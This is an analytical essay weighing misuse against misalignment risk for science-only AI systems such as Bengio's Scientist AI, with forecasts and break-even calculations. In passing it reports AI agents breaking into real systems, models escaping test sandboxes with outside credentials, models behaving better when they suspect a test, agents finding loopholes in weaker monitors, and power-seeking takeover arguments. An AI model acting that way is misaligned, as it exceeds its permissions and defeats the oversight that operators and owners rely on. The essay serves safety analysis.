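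Attackers also face obstacles outside science, such as the need for secrecy, practical skill and money. But they can skip safety trials and don't have to persuade millions of people to change their behavior. If a capable group lacks only one piece of technical knowledge, a science-only AI could remove its last obstacle at once, while a defender with a finished vaccine design still has most of the work ahead. AI that speeds up pathogen biology therefore probably helps attackers more at first, unless governments have already built the capacity to test and manufacture the defenses it helps design.

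Defences that work against any pathogen need little hazardous knowledge. An AI could design better diodes, quieter fans or more comfortable respirators without knowing how to alter a virus. Developers could leave virology out of its training data and still get much of the defensive benefit, even if they published the weights.

A STEM AI could do most of that engineering, but it could not predict whether people would wear the respirator or leave the fan on. Scientist AI could predict this, and it could also estimate which trial or advertising campaign a health agency would learn the most from. Neither system could install the lamps and other equipment, which do not reduce $H$ until they are installed.

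## Which danger arrives first

Governments and companies need years to put most defences against misuse in place. Whether they have that long depends on how soon AI systems become able to do serious harm, and on whether that harm first comes from a person misusing a system or from a system acting on its own.

*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a forum essay from 2022, argues that misuse comes first. AI improves in steps, and each new ability starts in one research group and soon reaches everyone else. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E blocked pornography and pictures of famous people, but people made both once an open alternative was available. The essay concludes that a system that is not yet superhuman will be able to do great harm if told to, and that someone will tell it to.

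In a reply to a commenter, the author argues that misalignment should come later than misuse because it becomes a serious problem only when people can no longer thoroughly check what an AI produces. In principle, an image generator could hide hypnotic messages in its pictures, but nobody worries about this because the model has no concept of such a plan and couldn't carry it out. However, people can already use the same model to hurt someone.

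The essay was a response to the Future Fund, a grantmaker that had put the chance of catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if human-level AI arrives by 2070. The author objects that this figure leaves out an earlier hurdle:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{reach the problem}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{reach it}).$$

If 15% is the second factor, the overall risk is lower. The author puts it well below 5%, which would require a first factor under one-third. The author suggests that a misuse disaster might come first, or that governments might halt AI research to prevent one. Solving misuse might also make misalignment less likely, which would lower the second factor instead. The author doesn't estimate these effects separately, but together they would have to remove more than two-thirds of the risk.

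One commenter replied that misuse can keep humanity from reaching the problem of misalignment only if it nearly causes extinction. That seems mostly right. Even after an attack that killed a million people, some company would probably still be training agents a few years later.

The order of arrival also doesn't settle which problem to work on first. Suppose misuse becomes dangerous in two years and its safeguards take one year to build, while misalignment becomes dangerous in five years and takes five years to solve. Work on misalignment then has to start today, and work on misuse can wait a year. The earlier arrival of misuse is a reason to work on it first only if the gap between the two dangers is long enough to deal with them in turn.

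### When developers declared their models dangerous to misuse

Developers' safety frameworks give the clearest dates. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent that July and treated it as High in biological and chemical capability, the level below Critical in its Preparedness Framework for rating dangerous abilities.

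Both decisions were precautionary. The laboratory trial described earlier used models from about the same time and did not find that they helped beginners complete the core tasks. The dates therefore show when companies could no longer confidently rule out dangerous misuse, which may have been before the models became dangerous.

The ratings have since become firmer. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 reaches the company's threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not the one for novel weapons. The two thresholds roughly match Sandbrink's distinction between a wider pool of people capable of harm and a higher ceiling on harm. Developers say their models have reached the first stage but not the second. The thresholds can change, however, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated one for novel weapons.

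OpenAI's ratings in biology show a similar pattern. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company's two new models, released in November, are still rated High for biology and chemistry. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) doubts that they deserve the Critical rating there but isn't sure. He notes that they did slightly worse than before on the lower-level biology tests and made a little progress on the harder ones.

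Some people also seem to be trying to misuse AI. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that the users included state-backed research groups. Leong's headline goes further than Anthropic's wording, since research that could support a weapon may have another purpose.

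In biology, events have mostly followed the order that the essay predicted, but cybersecurity looks different. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A criminal could use that ability, but so could an agent acting without permission, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July.

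The difference is probably that someone has to handle the materials for a biological weapon, which a human attacker can do more easily than software can. A cyberattack requires no physical work, so a system good enough to help a criminal carry one out is nearly good enough to do it alone. The sequence argument is therefore strongest for the kinds of misuse that science-only AI is most likely to assist.

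### When AI might become dangerous on its own

Autonomous danger is harder to date because it depends on what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. Forecasters often use the automation of AI research as a proxy for it. If AI systems can design their successors with little human help, their abilities could grow faster than people can check them. This milestone is only a rough guide, because a system could reach it without being misaligned, and a less capable system could still do harm.

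GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for self-improvement, which Infobae describes as the ability to contribute to improving AI systems. The release came sixteen months after ChatGPT agent was rated High in biology. The shared label doesn't mean the two abilities are equally dangerous, but sixteen months is a short time to solve one problem before starting on the other. OpenAI also reached this level before declaring any model Critical in biology. If that order holds, AI could be speeding up its own development considerably before it can help experts make entirely new kinds of weapon.

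Tests of what models tend to do give mixed evidence. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than earlier Claude models did, and a model may behave better when it suspects a test.

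**The fast view.** The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, revised its forecasts several times during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system good enough that a company using it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave only slightly earlier dates.

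The forecasts then changed sharply. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. The term means that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

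Their main reason was a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which matches $2^{0.8}$. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

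The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top. A speed-up of 1.2 would have been little surprise. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions, so outsiders can't fully check those conclusions.

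Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. One extends the recent improvement in AI "research taste", or skill at choosing worthwhile experiments, in a straight line. Another extrapolates from Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. Several of the methods rely on the same evidence about recent progress at one company, so their agreement provides less support than it would if they were independent. An earlier comparison suggested slower progress. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

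Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts of rapid AI progress depend too much on benchmarks. Benchmark tasks need clear answers that a computer can grade, and real research is messier. OpenAI has published data on the length of tasks that AI completes inside the company with 80% success. Naam says this length grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or the usual trend lines predicted. Google's data also suggest that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks.

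Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, while METR's study covers only Anthropic. Both could be right if Anthropic is ahead. They also measure different things. AI that cannot yet handle a long task alone could still speed up research by doing many short ones.

A broader survey gives a much later date. In 2023, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked AI researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Together they gave a 50% chance by 2047. AI could automate AI research long before it could do every task that well. The survey also took place three years before METR's study came out, and the experts surveyed on biological risk predicted AI's progress in virology several years too late.

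In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz takes a position between these views. He puts the probability of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause.

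A deliberate slowdown has begun on a small scale. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company has postponed the main training run for its next generation of models from November to January to improve security and alignment. The delay is at least six weeks and may be extended. Forecasters disagree by far more than six weeks, but a longer pause across the industry would invalidate the fast forecasts, which assume little slowdown.

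### Whether a restricted alternative would come too late

Short timelines make misalignment more urgent, which strengthens the case for systems without goals, but they also leave less time to build them. Rob Wiblin put this objection to Bengio in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in April 2026, asking what would stop companies from dismissing Scientist AI as a nice theory they had no time for.

Bengio proposes building science-only AI in stages. He wants a plan that produces an "anytime answer", meaning something useful whenever time runs out, with stronger guarantees if there is more time. The first product would be a predictor that checks the actions existing agents propose and blocks the dangerous ones. Companies could add it to the monitors they already use without changing how they train their agents. If it prevented some accidents, there would be more time to build the more ambitious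 versions.

He also thinks the work is closer to current practice than critics assume. Scientist AI could use the same kinds of neural network and the same raw data as today's models, but with a different training objective and different data labels. His team plans to train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to train a larger existing model further with the new objective, which costs much less than training one from scratch.

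That second plan would produce a capable guard soonest, so it is the most likely to be ready in time, but Bengio acknowledges that it gives up the theorem's formal guarantee, which requires training from scratch. He expects the guard to be good enough anyway and hopes experiments will show deception falling as the extra training continues. That is worth testing, but the results would be no stronger in kind than the evidence companies already offer for their own methods.

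A small guard might also fail against a much more capable agent. Bengio says a guard needs less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm, but warns that an agent could find loopholes in a monitor less intelligent than itself. Wiblin suggests that an independent guard would still help, because developers would have built it differently from the agent and it might be less likely to share the agent's faults.

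Money is another constraint. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and expected governments to bring the total into the hundreds of millions, but Bengio says a full-scale model would cost billions. He wanted to speed up the engineering over the following year or two, and said the agentic version, which customers are most likely to want, might take years. If the fast forecasts are right, a modest guard could be ready before automated AI research, but a full replacement for today's agents almost certainly couldn't. If Naam is right, there may be time for both.

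Wiblin also explains why many safety researchers prefer to improve the current approach. If the chance of disaster is 50% and fixing the most reckless practices would reduce it to 10%, a perfect new design could then remove only the remaining 10 percentage points. The fixes should therefore come first when there isn't time for both. Bengio replies that both are possible because his project would cost a small fraction of what companies spend, and that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable to him. His argument for hedging is convincing as long as the project doesn't take many people away from urgent repairs, but it doesn't show that the project will finish in time.

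The objection applies less to other science-only systems. Narrow biological design tools already exist, and university groups can afford to train new ones. But these tools don't stop anyone from building agents, so they reduce misalignment risk only where people use them instead of an agent.

In the same interview, Bengio, the leading advocate of Scientist AI, says that a small group misusing AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is now probably more likely than loss of control. He explains that he now sees a technical way to avoid unintended loss of control. Someone who thinks that solution will come too late therefore has less reason to share his ranking.

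### How a small yearly risk adds up

If dangerous autonomy is decades away, misuse has longer to cause a disaster first. Let $h$ be the chance of a catastrophic attack in any one year. The chance of getting through a year without one is $1 - h$, so if that chance stays the same, the chance of at least one attack in $T$ years is

$$1 - (1 - h)^T.$$

The expert survey described earlier gives two values for $h$, a baseline of 0.3% for a large human-caused epidemic and 1.5% if AI could match top virologists.

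| Yearly risk | Over 5 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| 1.5% | 7.3% | 26% |

AI accounts for only the difference between the rows, which is about 6 percentage points over five years and 20 over twenty years. If automated AI research arrives at the end of 2027, misuse has only about a year to cause such an epidemic first, and the chance of that is 1.5% even at the higher rate. If nothing comparable arrives until 2050, the chance at the same rate is about 30%.

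The constant rate is an assumption, and probably a poor one over twenty years. Better models could raise the rate, particularly if open versions keep following closed ones within months, while DNA screening and cleaner air could lower it. When the rate changes from year to year, the formula becomes

$$1 - (1 - h_1)(1 - h_2)\cdots(1 - h_T).$$

For example, if the annual risk is 1.5% for five years and better defences then cut it to 0.3%, the chance of at least one attack over twenty years is about 11%, less than half the 26% in the table.

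Slowing down AI development would also affect this sum. A pause would give Bengio's team and others more time to work on misalignment, but people would still have the models they've already downloaded, so some misuse risk would continue. Governments could use the same years to install the defences that lower $h$. If they don't, delaying dangerous autonomy would also add years in which somebody might carry out an attack.

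## Weighing the two risks in one calculation

Restricting an AI to science can make one catastrophe less likely and another more likely, and one may be far more harmful than the other. So even a reliable forecast of when each danger will arrive wouldn't settle whether to restrict the AI.

Let $a$ be the chance of a misalignment catastrophe with an unrestricted system and $a'$ the chance with a restricted one. Let $u$ and $u'$ be the same two chances for a misuse catastrophe, over the same period. If a misalignment catastrophe is $w$ times as bad as a misuse one, restriction pays when

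$$w \times (a - a') > u' - u.$$

This rule splits each expected harm in the earlier inequality into a chance and a severity. It leaves out $B$, the benefit lost through restriction.

### Two invented examples

Nobody has measured these risks, so the figures here are invented. In a *high-risk example*, a general-purpose agent has a 5% chance of causing a misalignment catastrophe, and a science-only system has a 0.5% chance. The chance of a misuse catastrophe is 1% with the agent and 3% with the science-only system, perhaps because its developers trust it and let many more people use it.

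Restriction lowers misalignment risk by 4.5 percentage points and raises misuse risk by 2, so it is the better choice if $w$ is more than 2 ÷ 4.5, or about 0.44. It would be the better choice even if a misalignment catastrophe were only half as bad as a misuse catastrophe. But in the restricted system, misuse would be six times as likely as misalignment.

In a *low-risk example*, where agents are safer to begin with, restriction cuts the chance of a misalignment catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, while misuse risk still rises from 1% to 3%. Restriction again removes nine-tenths of the misalignment risk, but that is now only 0.9 percentage points, so $w$ has to exceed 2.2.

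If the two catastrophes are equally bad, restriction is right in the high-risk example and wrong in the low-risk one, even though misuse is the largest remaining risk in both. Knowing which risk is largest is therefore not enough to decide whether to restrict.

Severity also affects which risk is larger after restriction. In the high-risk example, misuse accounts for more of the remaining expected harm only if $w$ is below 6. Above that, misalignment accounts for more, even at a probability of 0.5%. So for any $w$ between 0.44 and 6, restriction is worthwhile and leaves misuse as the larger risk.

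The benefits lost through restriction raise the threshold for $w$. If losing them harms society as much as an extra percentage point of misuse risk would, $w$ has to exceed 0.67 in the high-risk example and 3.3 in the low-risk one.

### What the science-only system replaces

The answer also depends on what people would build instead. This table compares the science-only system from the high-risk example, with its 0.5% misalignment risk and 3% misuse risk, with four alternatives. The figures are again invented.

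| Alternative | Misalignment risk | Misuse risk | When the science-only system is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that fewer people can use | 5% | 1% | If $w$ exceeds 0.44 |
| An agent that gives the same people the same science | 5% | 3% | Always |
| No advanced AI | 0% | 0.5% | Never |
| A science-only system without hazardous biology | 0.5% | 1% | Never |

Misuse does not rise if frontier agents already know the same science, are available to the same people, and are just as likely to answer a dangerous request. Restriction then reduces the total risk however small $w$ is, and only lost benefits could count against it. Misuse might even fall, because a science-only system leaves more of the work to its user and is easier to reserve for known laboratories. Capable open models also make a rise in misuse less likely.

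If the alternative is no advanced AI, the science-only system adds both kinds of risk, and a higher $w$ makes it look worse. Its scientific benefits alone would have to justify building it. People who worry most about misalignment may therefore support science-only AI if it replaces agents but oppose it if there would otherwise be no agents. Having no advanced AI is a realistic alternative only if governments can stop everyone from building it.

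When the alternative is a science-only system that lacks hazardous biology, the developers are choosing which knowledge to include. The two systems in the table have the same misalignment risk, so $w$ does not affect the choice. The developers have to decide whether the vaccines and treatments that the extra knowledge makes possible are worth two percentage points of misuse risk.

Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote the 2020 book *The Precipice* about threats to humanity's survival, comes close to recommending this last alternative. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he points out that language models are not inherently agents, so laboratories might use non-agentic AI to help make agents safe, or governments might ban advanced agents and still benefit from other systems. He also expects language models to increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers remove the relevant abilities.

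These calculations assume that the science-only system replaces an agent, but other companies may build agents anyway. Suppose five companies each run an agent with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, or about 5% in total. If one company switches to a science-only system with a 0.1% chance, the total falls by only about 0.9 percentage points. If that switch raised misuse by the full 2 points, $w$ would have to exceed 2.2, the same as in the low-risk example. If it raised misuse by a fifth as much, the threshold would stay at 0.44.

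The fall could also be smaller than 0.9 points. Customers who want an agent may move to the other four companies, which would then run more agents. If all five agents share a flaw and would fail together, removing one hardly helps. A science-only system might still reduce the danger from the remaining agents if the other companies use it as a guard.

### The tradeoff between alignment and misuse

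In these examples, misuse rises because more people gain access to the science. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, give another reason why reducing one risk might increase the other. They discuss general AI that pursues goals, may be built into robots, and outperforms people at practically all intellectual work.

If such a system is misaligned, it may take power from humanity, since power is useful for almost any goal. If it is aligned with its operators, it will do what they want, and they may want to rule everyone else. Making the agent controllable reduces the risk that it takes over but increases the risk that its operators do, because a would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with an agent that ignores him.

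Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this tradeoff may be avoidable. An AI system aligned with everyone would consider everyone's interests. A system could also be aligned enough not to seize power but too unreliable to help with a long plan for misuse, though the reverse is also possible. They also distinguish a system that shares its operators' present goals from one that keeps following their goals as they change. The first is harder to misuse, but people may lose control of it later.

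Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still expect the two risks to trade off in practice. Methods that train a model to follow instructions work whether the instructions are good or bad. If developers reward a model for helpful and honest answers, it also becomes better at helping a terrorist. Developers usually also train it to refuse harmful requests, but people can often bypass or undo that training. They examined only a few methods and call the conclusion speculative.

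Part of this argument applies to science-only AI, since Scientist AI's honesty and calibration would also help a poisoner. But the point about control mostly doesn't apply. An agent that ignores its operators is useless to a dictator until somebody aligns it, and the molecule predictor doesn't have that problem to fix. The argument becomes relevant again when a user puts a full Scientist AI in a loop.

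In a footnote that bears more directly on restricted systems, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that lower agency reduces the risk of misalignment but raises the risk of misuse. A system without goals cannot want to resist misuse, whereas a superhuman agent that wanted to resist it would usually succeed.

That is true of the molecule predictor but less convincing for Scientist AI, whose Guardrail could withhold an answer without having goals. The comparison also assumes that developers have given the agent the goals they intended. If they can do that reliably, the misalignment risk is already small and there is less reason to restrict the system, as in the low-risk example. Otherwise, nobody should count on the agent to resist misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that many customers would not want an assistant that resists their instructions, and that less capable agents can make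 misuse more severe because they can act on a dangerous goal by themselves.

They conclude that alignment may be worth pursuing even if it always increases misuse risk, depending on how that increase compares with the reduction in misalignment risk. The break-even rule applies the same comparison to restriction and also accounts for the severity of each risk.

### How much worse a misalignment catastrophe would be

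The misuse that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe is a takeover by people. That might be almost as bad as a takeover by machines, in which case $w$ would be close to 1. Someone who misuses a science-only AI is more likely to make a weapon than to attempt a takeover. Most attacks with such a weapon would leave most of humanity alive, while a misaligned system that took over might kill everyone or permanently take control away from people. This suggests that $w$ is higher for science-only AI, but forecasters disagree about how often each kind of catastrophe would end in extinction.

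In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of short-range prediction. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reports their median forecasts for 2100 for AI, and Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports those for engineered pathogens. A catastrophe means that more than about 10% of people die within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 survive.

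| | Superforecasters | Specialists in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered-pathogen catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered-pathogen extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

By the superforecasters' figures, about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 1% of pathogen catastrophes. The specialists' figures give 25% for AI and 33% for pathogens. (Only seven biorisk specialists answered the final survey.)

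These shares can give a rough value for $w$. Let $s_A$ and $s_U$ be the shares of AI and pathogen catastrophes that end in extinction, and suppose extinction is $k$ times as bad as a catastrophe that most people survive. Then

$$w = \frac{1 + s_A(k - 1)}{1 + s_U(k - 1)}.$$

If someone counts only the deaths of people alive at the time, $k$ is at most about 10, because extinction kills ten times as many people as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population. At $k = 10$, $w$ is about 2.3 on the superforecasters' figures and about 0.8 on the specialists'. Someone who also counts the loss of all future generations would choose a much larger $k$. At $k = 100$, $w$ rises to 8.3 on the superforecasters' figures and stays at about 0.8 on the specialists'.

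Restriction is therefore worthwhile in the high-risk example whichever group is right. In the low-risk example, where $w$ has to exceed 2.2, it is barely worthwhile at $k = 10$ on the superforecasters' figures and not worthwhile on the specialists'.

The calculation is crude. The AI forecasts include catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI, and the pathogen forecasts include weapons that people make without AI. Dividing one group's median by another median also isn't the same as asking each person for the ratio. But the calculation shows that believing misalignment would be far worse depends heavily on believing that few pathogen attacks could end in extinction.

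Ord's estimates for the century to 2120 are higher than the superforecasters'. Hadshar's comparison lists Ord's chance of an existential catastrophe as 10% from AI and 3.3% from engineered pandemics. Ord defines such a catastrophe in both cases as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so treating the two as equally bad gives a $w$ of 1. A restriction that halved his AI risk would then be worthwhile unless it raised his pandemic risk from 3.3% to more than 8.3%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's caution that his figures are meant to show "the right order of magnitude", not a precise probability.

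Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, argues that Ord gives too little support for the pandemic figure. Ord describes laboratory leaks, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of biotechnology, but Thorstad points out that sceptical experts accept most of these facts too. None of them establishes that a pathogen could permanently destroy civilisation. A commenter replied that biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than today, and that nobody could have direct evidence of that yet.

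If Thorstad is right about pandemics, fewer misuse catastrophes would end in extinction, which raises $w$ and strengthens the case for restriction. But he also criticises high estimates of AI risk in the same series, and if he is right about those too, restriction has less misalignment risk to remove.

A smaller misuse catastrophe also gives a higher $w$, and most forecasts of AI-assisted attacks concern events far smaller than the loss of a tenth of humanity. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled epidemics caused deliberately by individuals or very small groups. He estimates that if AI passed two thresholds for helping such attackers and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90% range for the higher death toll is 1,200 to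 305,000. Experts and superforecasters who reviewed the model gave a median of 8,000.

The most recent comparable forecasts for AI come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey conducted in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The survey did not separate misuse from misalignment.

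Expected deaths put these two sets of estimates on the same scale. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so Righetti's extra 12,000 deaths a year are equivalent to about a 0.0015% chance each year of losing that many people. A 10% chance of that loss by 2100 is about 0.14% a year. Restriction would therefore have to remove only about a hundredth of that AI risk to offset the extra deaths, or about a quarter at the top of Righetti's range.

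This comparison leaves out attacks by states, which Righetti did not model, and any misuse by larger groups. It also attributes the whole increase in deaths to restriction, although an unrestricted system with the same knowledge would also cause much of it. These two simplifications bias the result in opposite directions.

The forecasting record so far gives little reason to trust superforecasters over specialists, or specialists over superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyses the 38 questions whose answers are now known. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, while specialists gave them 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The participants with the best short-range forecasts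 were no more or less worried about long-term risks than the others.

The general forecasts also include futures in which nobody builds very capable AI. Hadshar reports that when the tournament's organisers asked participants to assume human-level AI by 2070, the median forecast of extinction caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among AI specialists. These conditional figures are better suited to deciding on a restriction, because that decision arises only if such a system is possible. A fair comparison would also need forecasts of misuse under the same assumption.

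### Whether misuse is the more concrete danger

As of late 2026, there are early signs of both dangers, but no one has observed either catastrophe. Developers' own agents have broken into real systems. The evidence on misuse is mixed, since it includes both the researchers Anthropic blocked and the laboratory trial's null result. People who put misuse first often call it concrete and misalignment speculative, a description that was reasonable in 2020 but fits the current evidence less well.

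Both worries depend on an argument that small problems could become catastrophic. For misalignment, it is the argument about seeking power. Sharadin objects that extreme power often wouldn't serve an AI's goal better than moderate power, and that trying to seize it has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior system, and that some goals have no natural limit. For example, a system that wants as much pleasure as possible could always use more resources, unlike one that wants to have fun tonight.

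Other critics expect an AI's behaviour to come from many separate habits that training rewarded rather than one overall goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that those habits could include seeking power, as they do in some people. They accept that the argument needs extensive empirical evidence to establish it. They also compare misaligned AI to superintelligent aliens on their way to Earth. Few people would find the aliens' arrival reassuring, even if every argument about what the aliens want were flawed.

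The argument that misuse could become catastrophic has gaps too. Williams reports that many forecasters in the tournament doubted that states or terrorists would want a weapon they can't aim. No known or suspected biological attack has killed 100,000 people, and the median biorisk specialist expected none to do so by 2050. The specialists still gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100.

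Williams suggests that some specialists may have been thinking of other routes, such as an AI system deliberately releasing a pathogen. An AI that did this on its own initiative would be misaligned, so some of the apparent support for a high misuse risk may come from people who fear misaligned AI.

Disagreement among forecasters doesn't clearly show that misuse is better understood either. The tournament's specialists and superforecasters differed by a factor of about eight on the chance of extinction from AI, and by a factor of 100 on the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens. For smaller catastrophes, the gap was somewhat wider for AI, a factor of about six compared with four for pathogens.

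The 2026 survey also covered much smaller disasters, and the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, and deliberate human weaponisation of AI ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. Many forecasters evidently don't think a deliberate attack with an AI-assisted weapon is the most likely first disaster.

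Misuse is more concrete than misalignment in one important respect, because we know that some people have the motive. Aum Shinrikyo and others have tried to kill large numbers of people. People still dispute whether a misaligned system would have a comparable motive.

Uncertainty about a risk doesn't make it small. Someone who thinks the chance of a misalignment catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should put the average, about 5%, into the break-even rule. Someone who is 90% confident in the lower figure should still use about 1.1%. A sceptic can reasonably end up near the low-risk example, but would have to be very confident to end up at zero. The same reasoning applies to misuse, where the top of Righetti's range is about twenty times his central estimate.

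### How both sides can use the precautionary principle

Bengio and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle against superintelligent agents, but someone who fears misuse can invoke it against science-only AI. Nobody knows how likely a widely available system with superhuman skill in chemistry and biology is to lead to a terrible attack, so by that reasoning its developers should not release it until they can show that people won't use it for one. A doctor could also invoke the principle against inaction, because the next natural pandemic might kill millions of people whom an AI-designed vaccine would have saved.

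Applied evenly, the principle counts against every option, including doing nothing, so it can guide a choice only when combined with a rule for comparing the dangers. One such rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If a misaligned agent could cause extinction and an attack with science-only AI could kill at most hundreds of millions, this rule favours restriction. If an engineered pathogen could also cause extinction, both options have the same worst outcome and the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

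The worst-outcome rule also ignores probability. It would justify a restriction that eliminated a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction even if the restriction almost guaranteed an attack that killed millions. Most people would reject that, including most of those who invoke precaution against agents.

A more useful version favours choices that people can reverse. A developer that starts with a closed science-only system without hazardous biology can add knowledge or widen access later, but nobody can recall published weights or be sure of recapturing an agent that has escaped. Under this version, people who fear misalignment have to accept limits on who can use the system they favour, and people who fear misuse have to recognise that closing an agent doesn't make it safe. Favouring reversible choices can still delay treatments, and the deaths of patients in the meantime are irreversible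 too.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list measures that probably lower the chances of catastrophe from both misuse and misalignment, including less competitive pressure between developers, independent risk assessments before release, legal liability for harm and checks on customers. People who disagree about $w$ in the break-even rule can still support these measures, though they are likely to do more against misuse.
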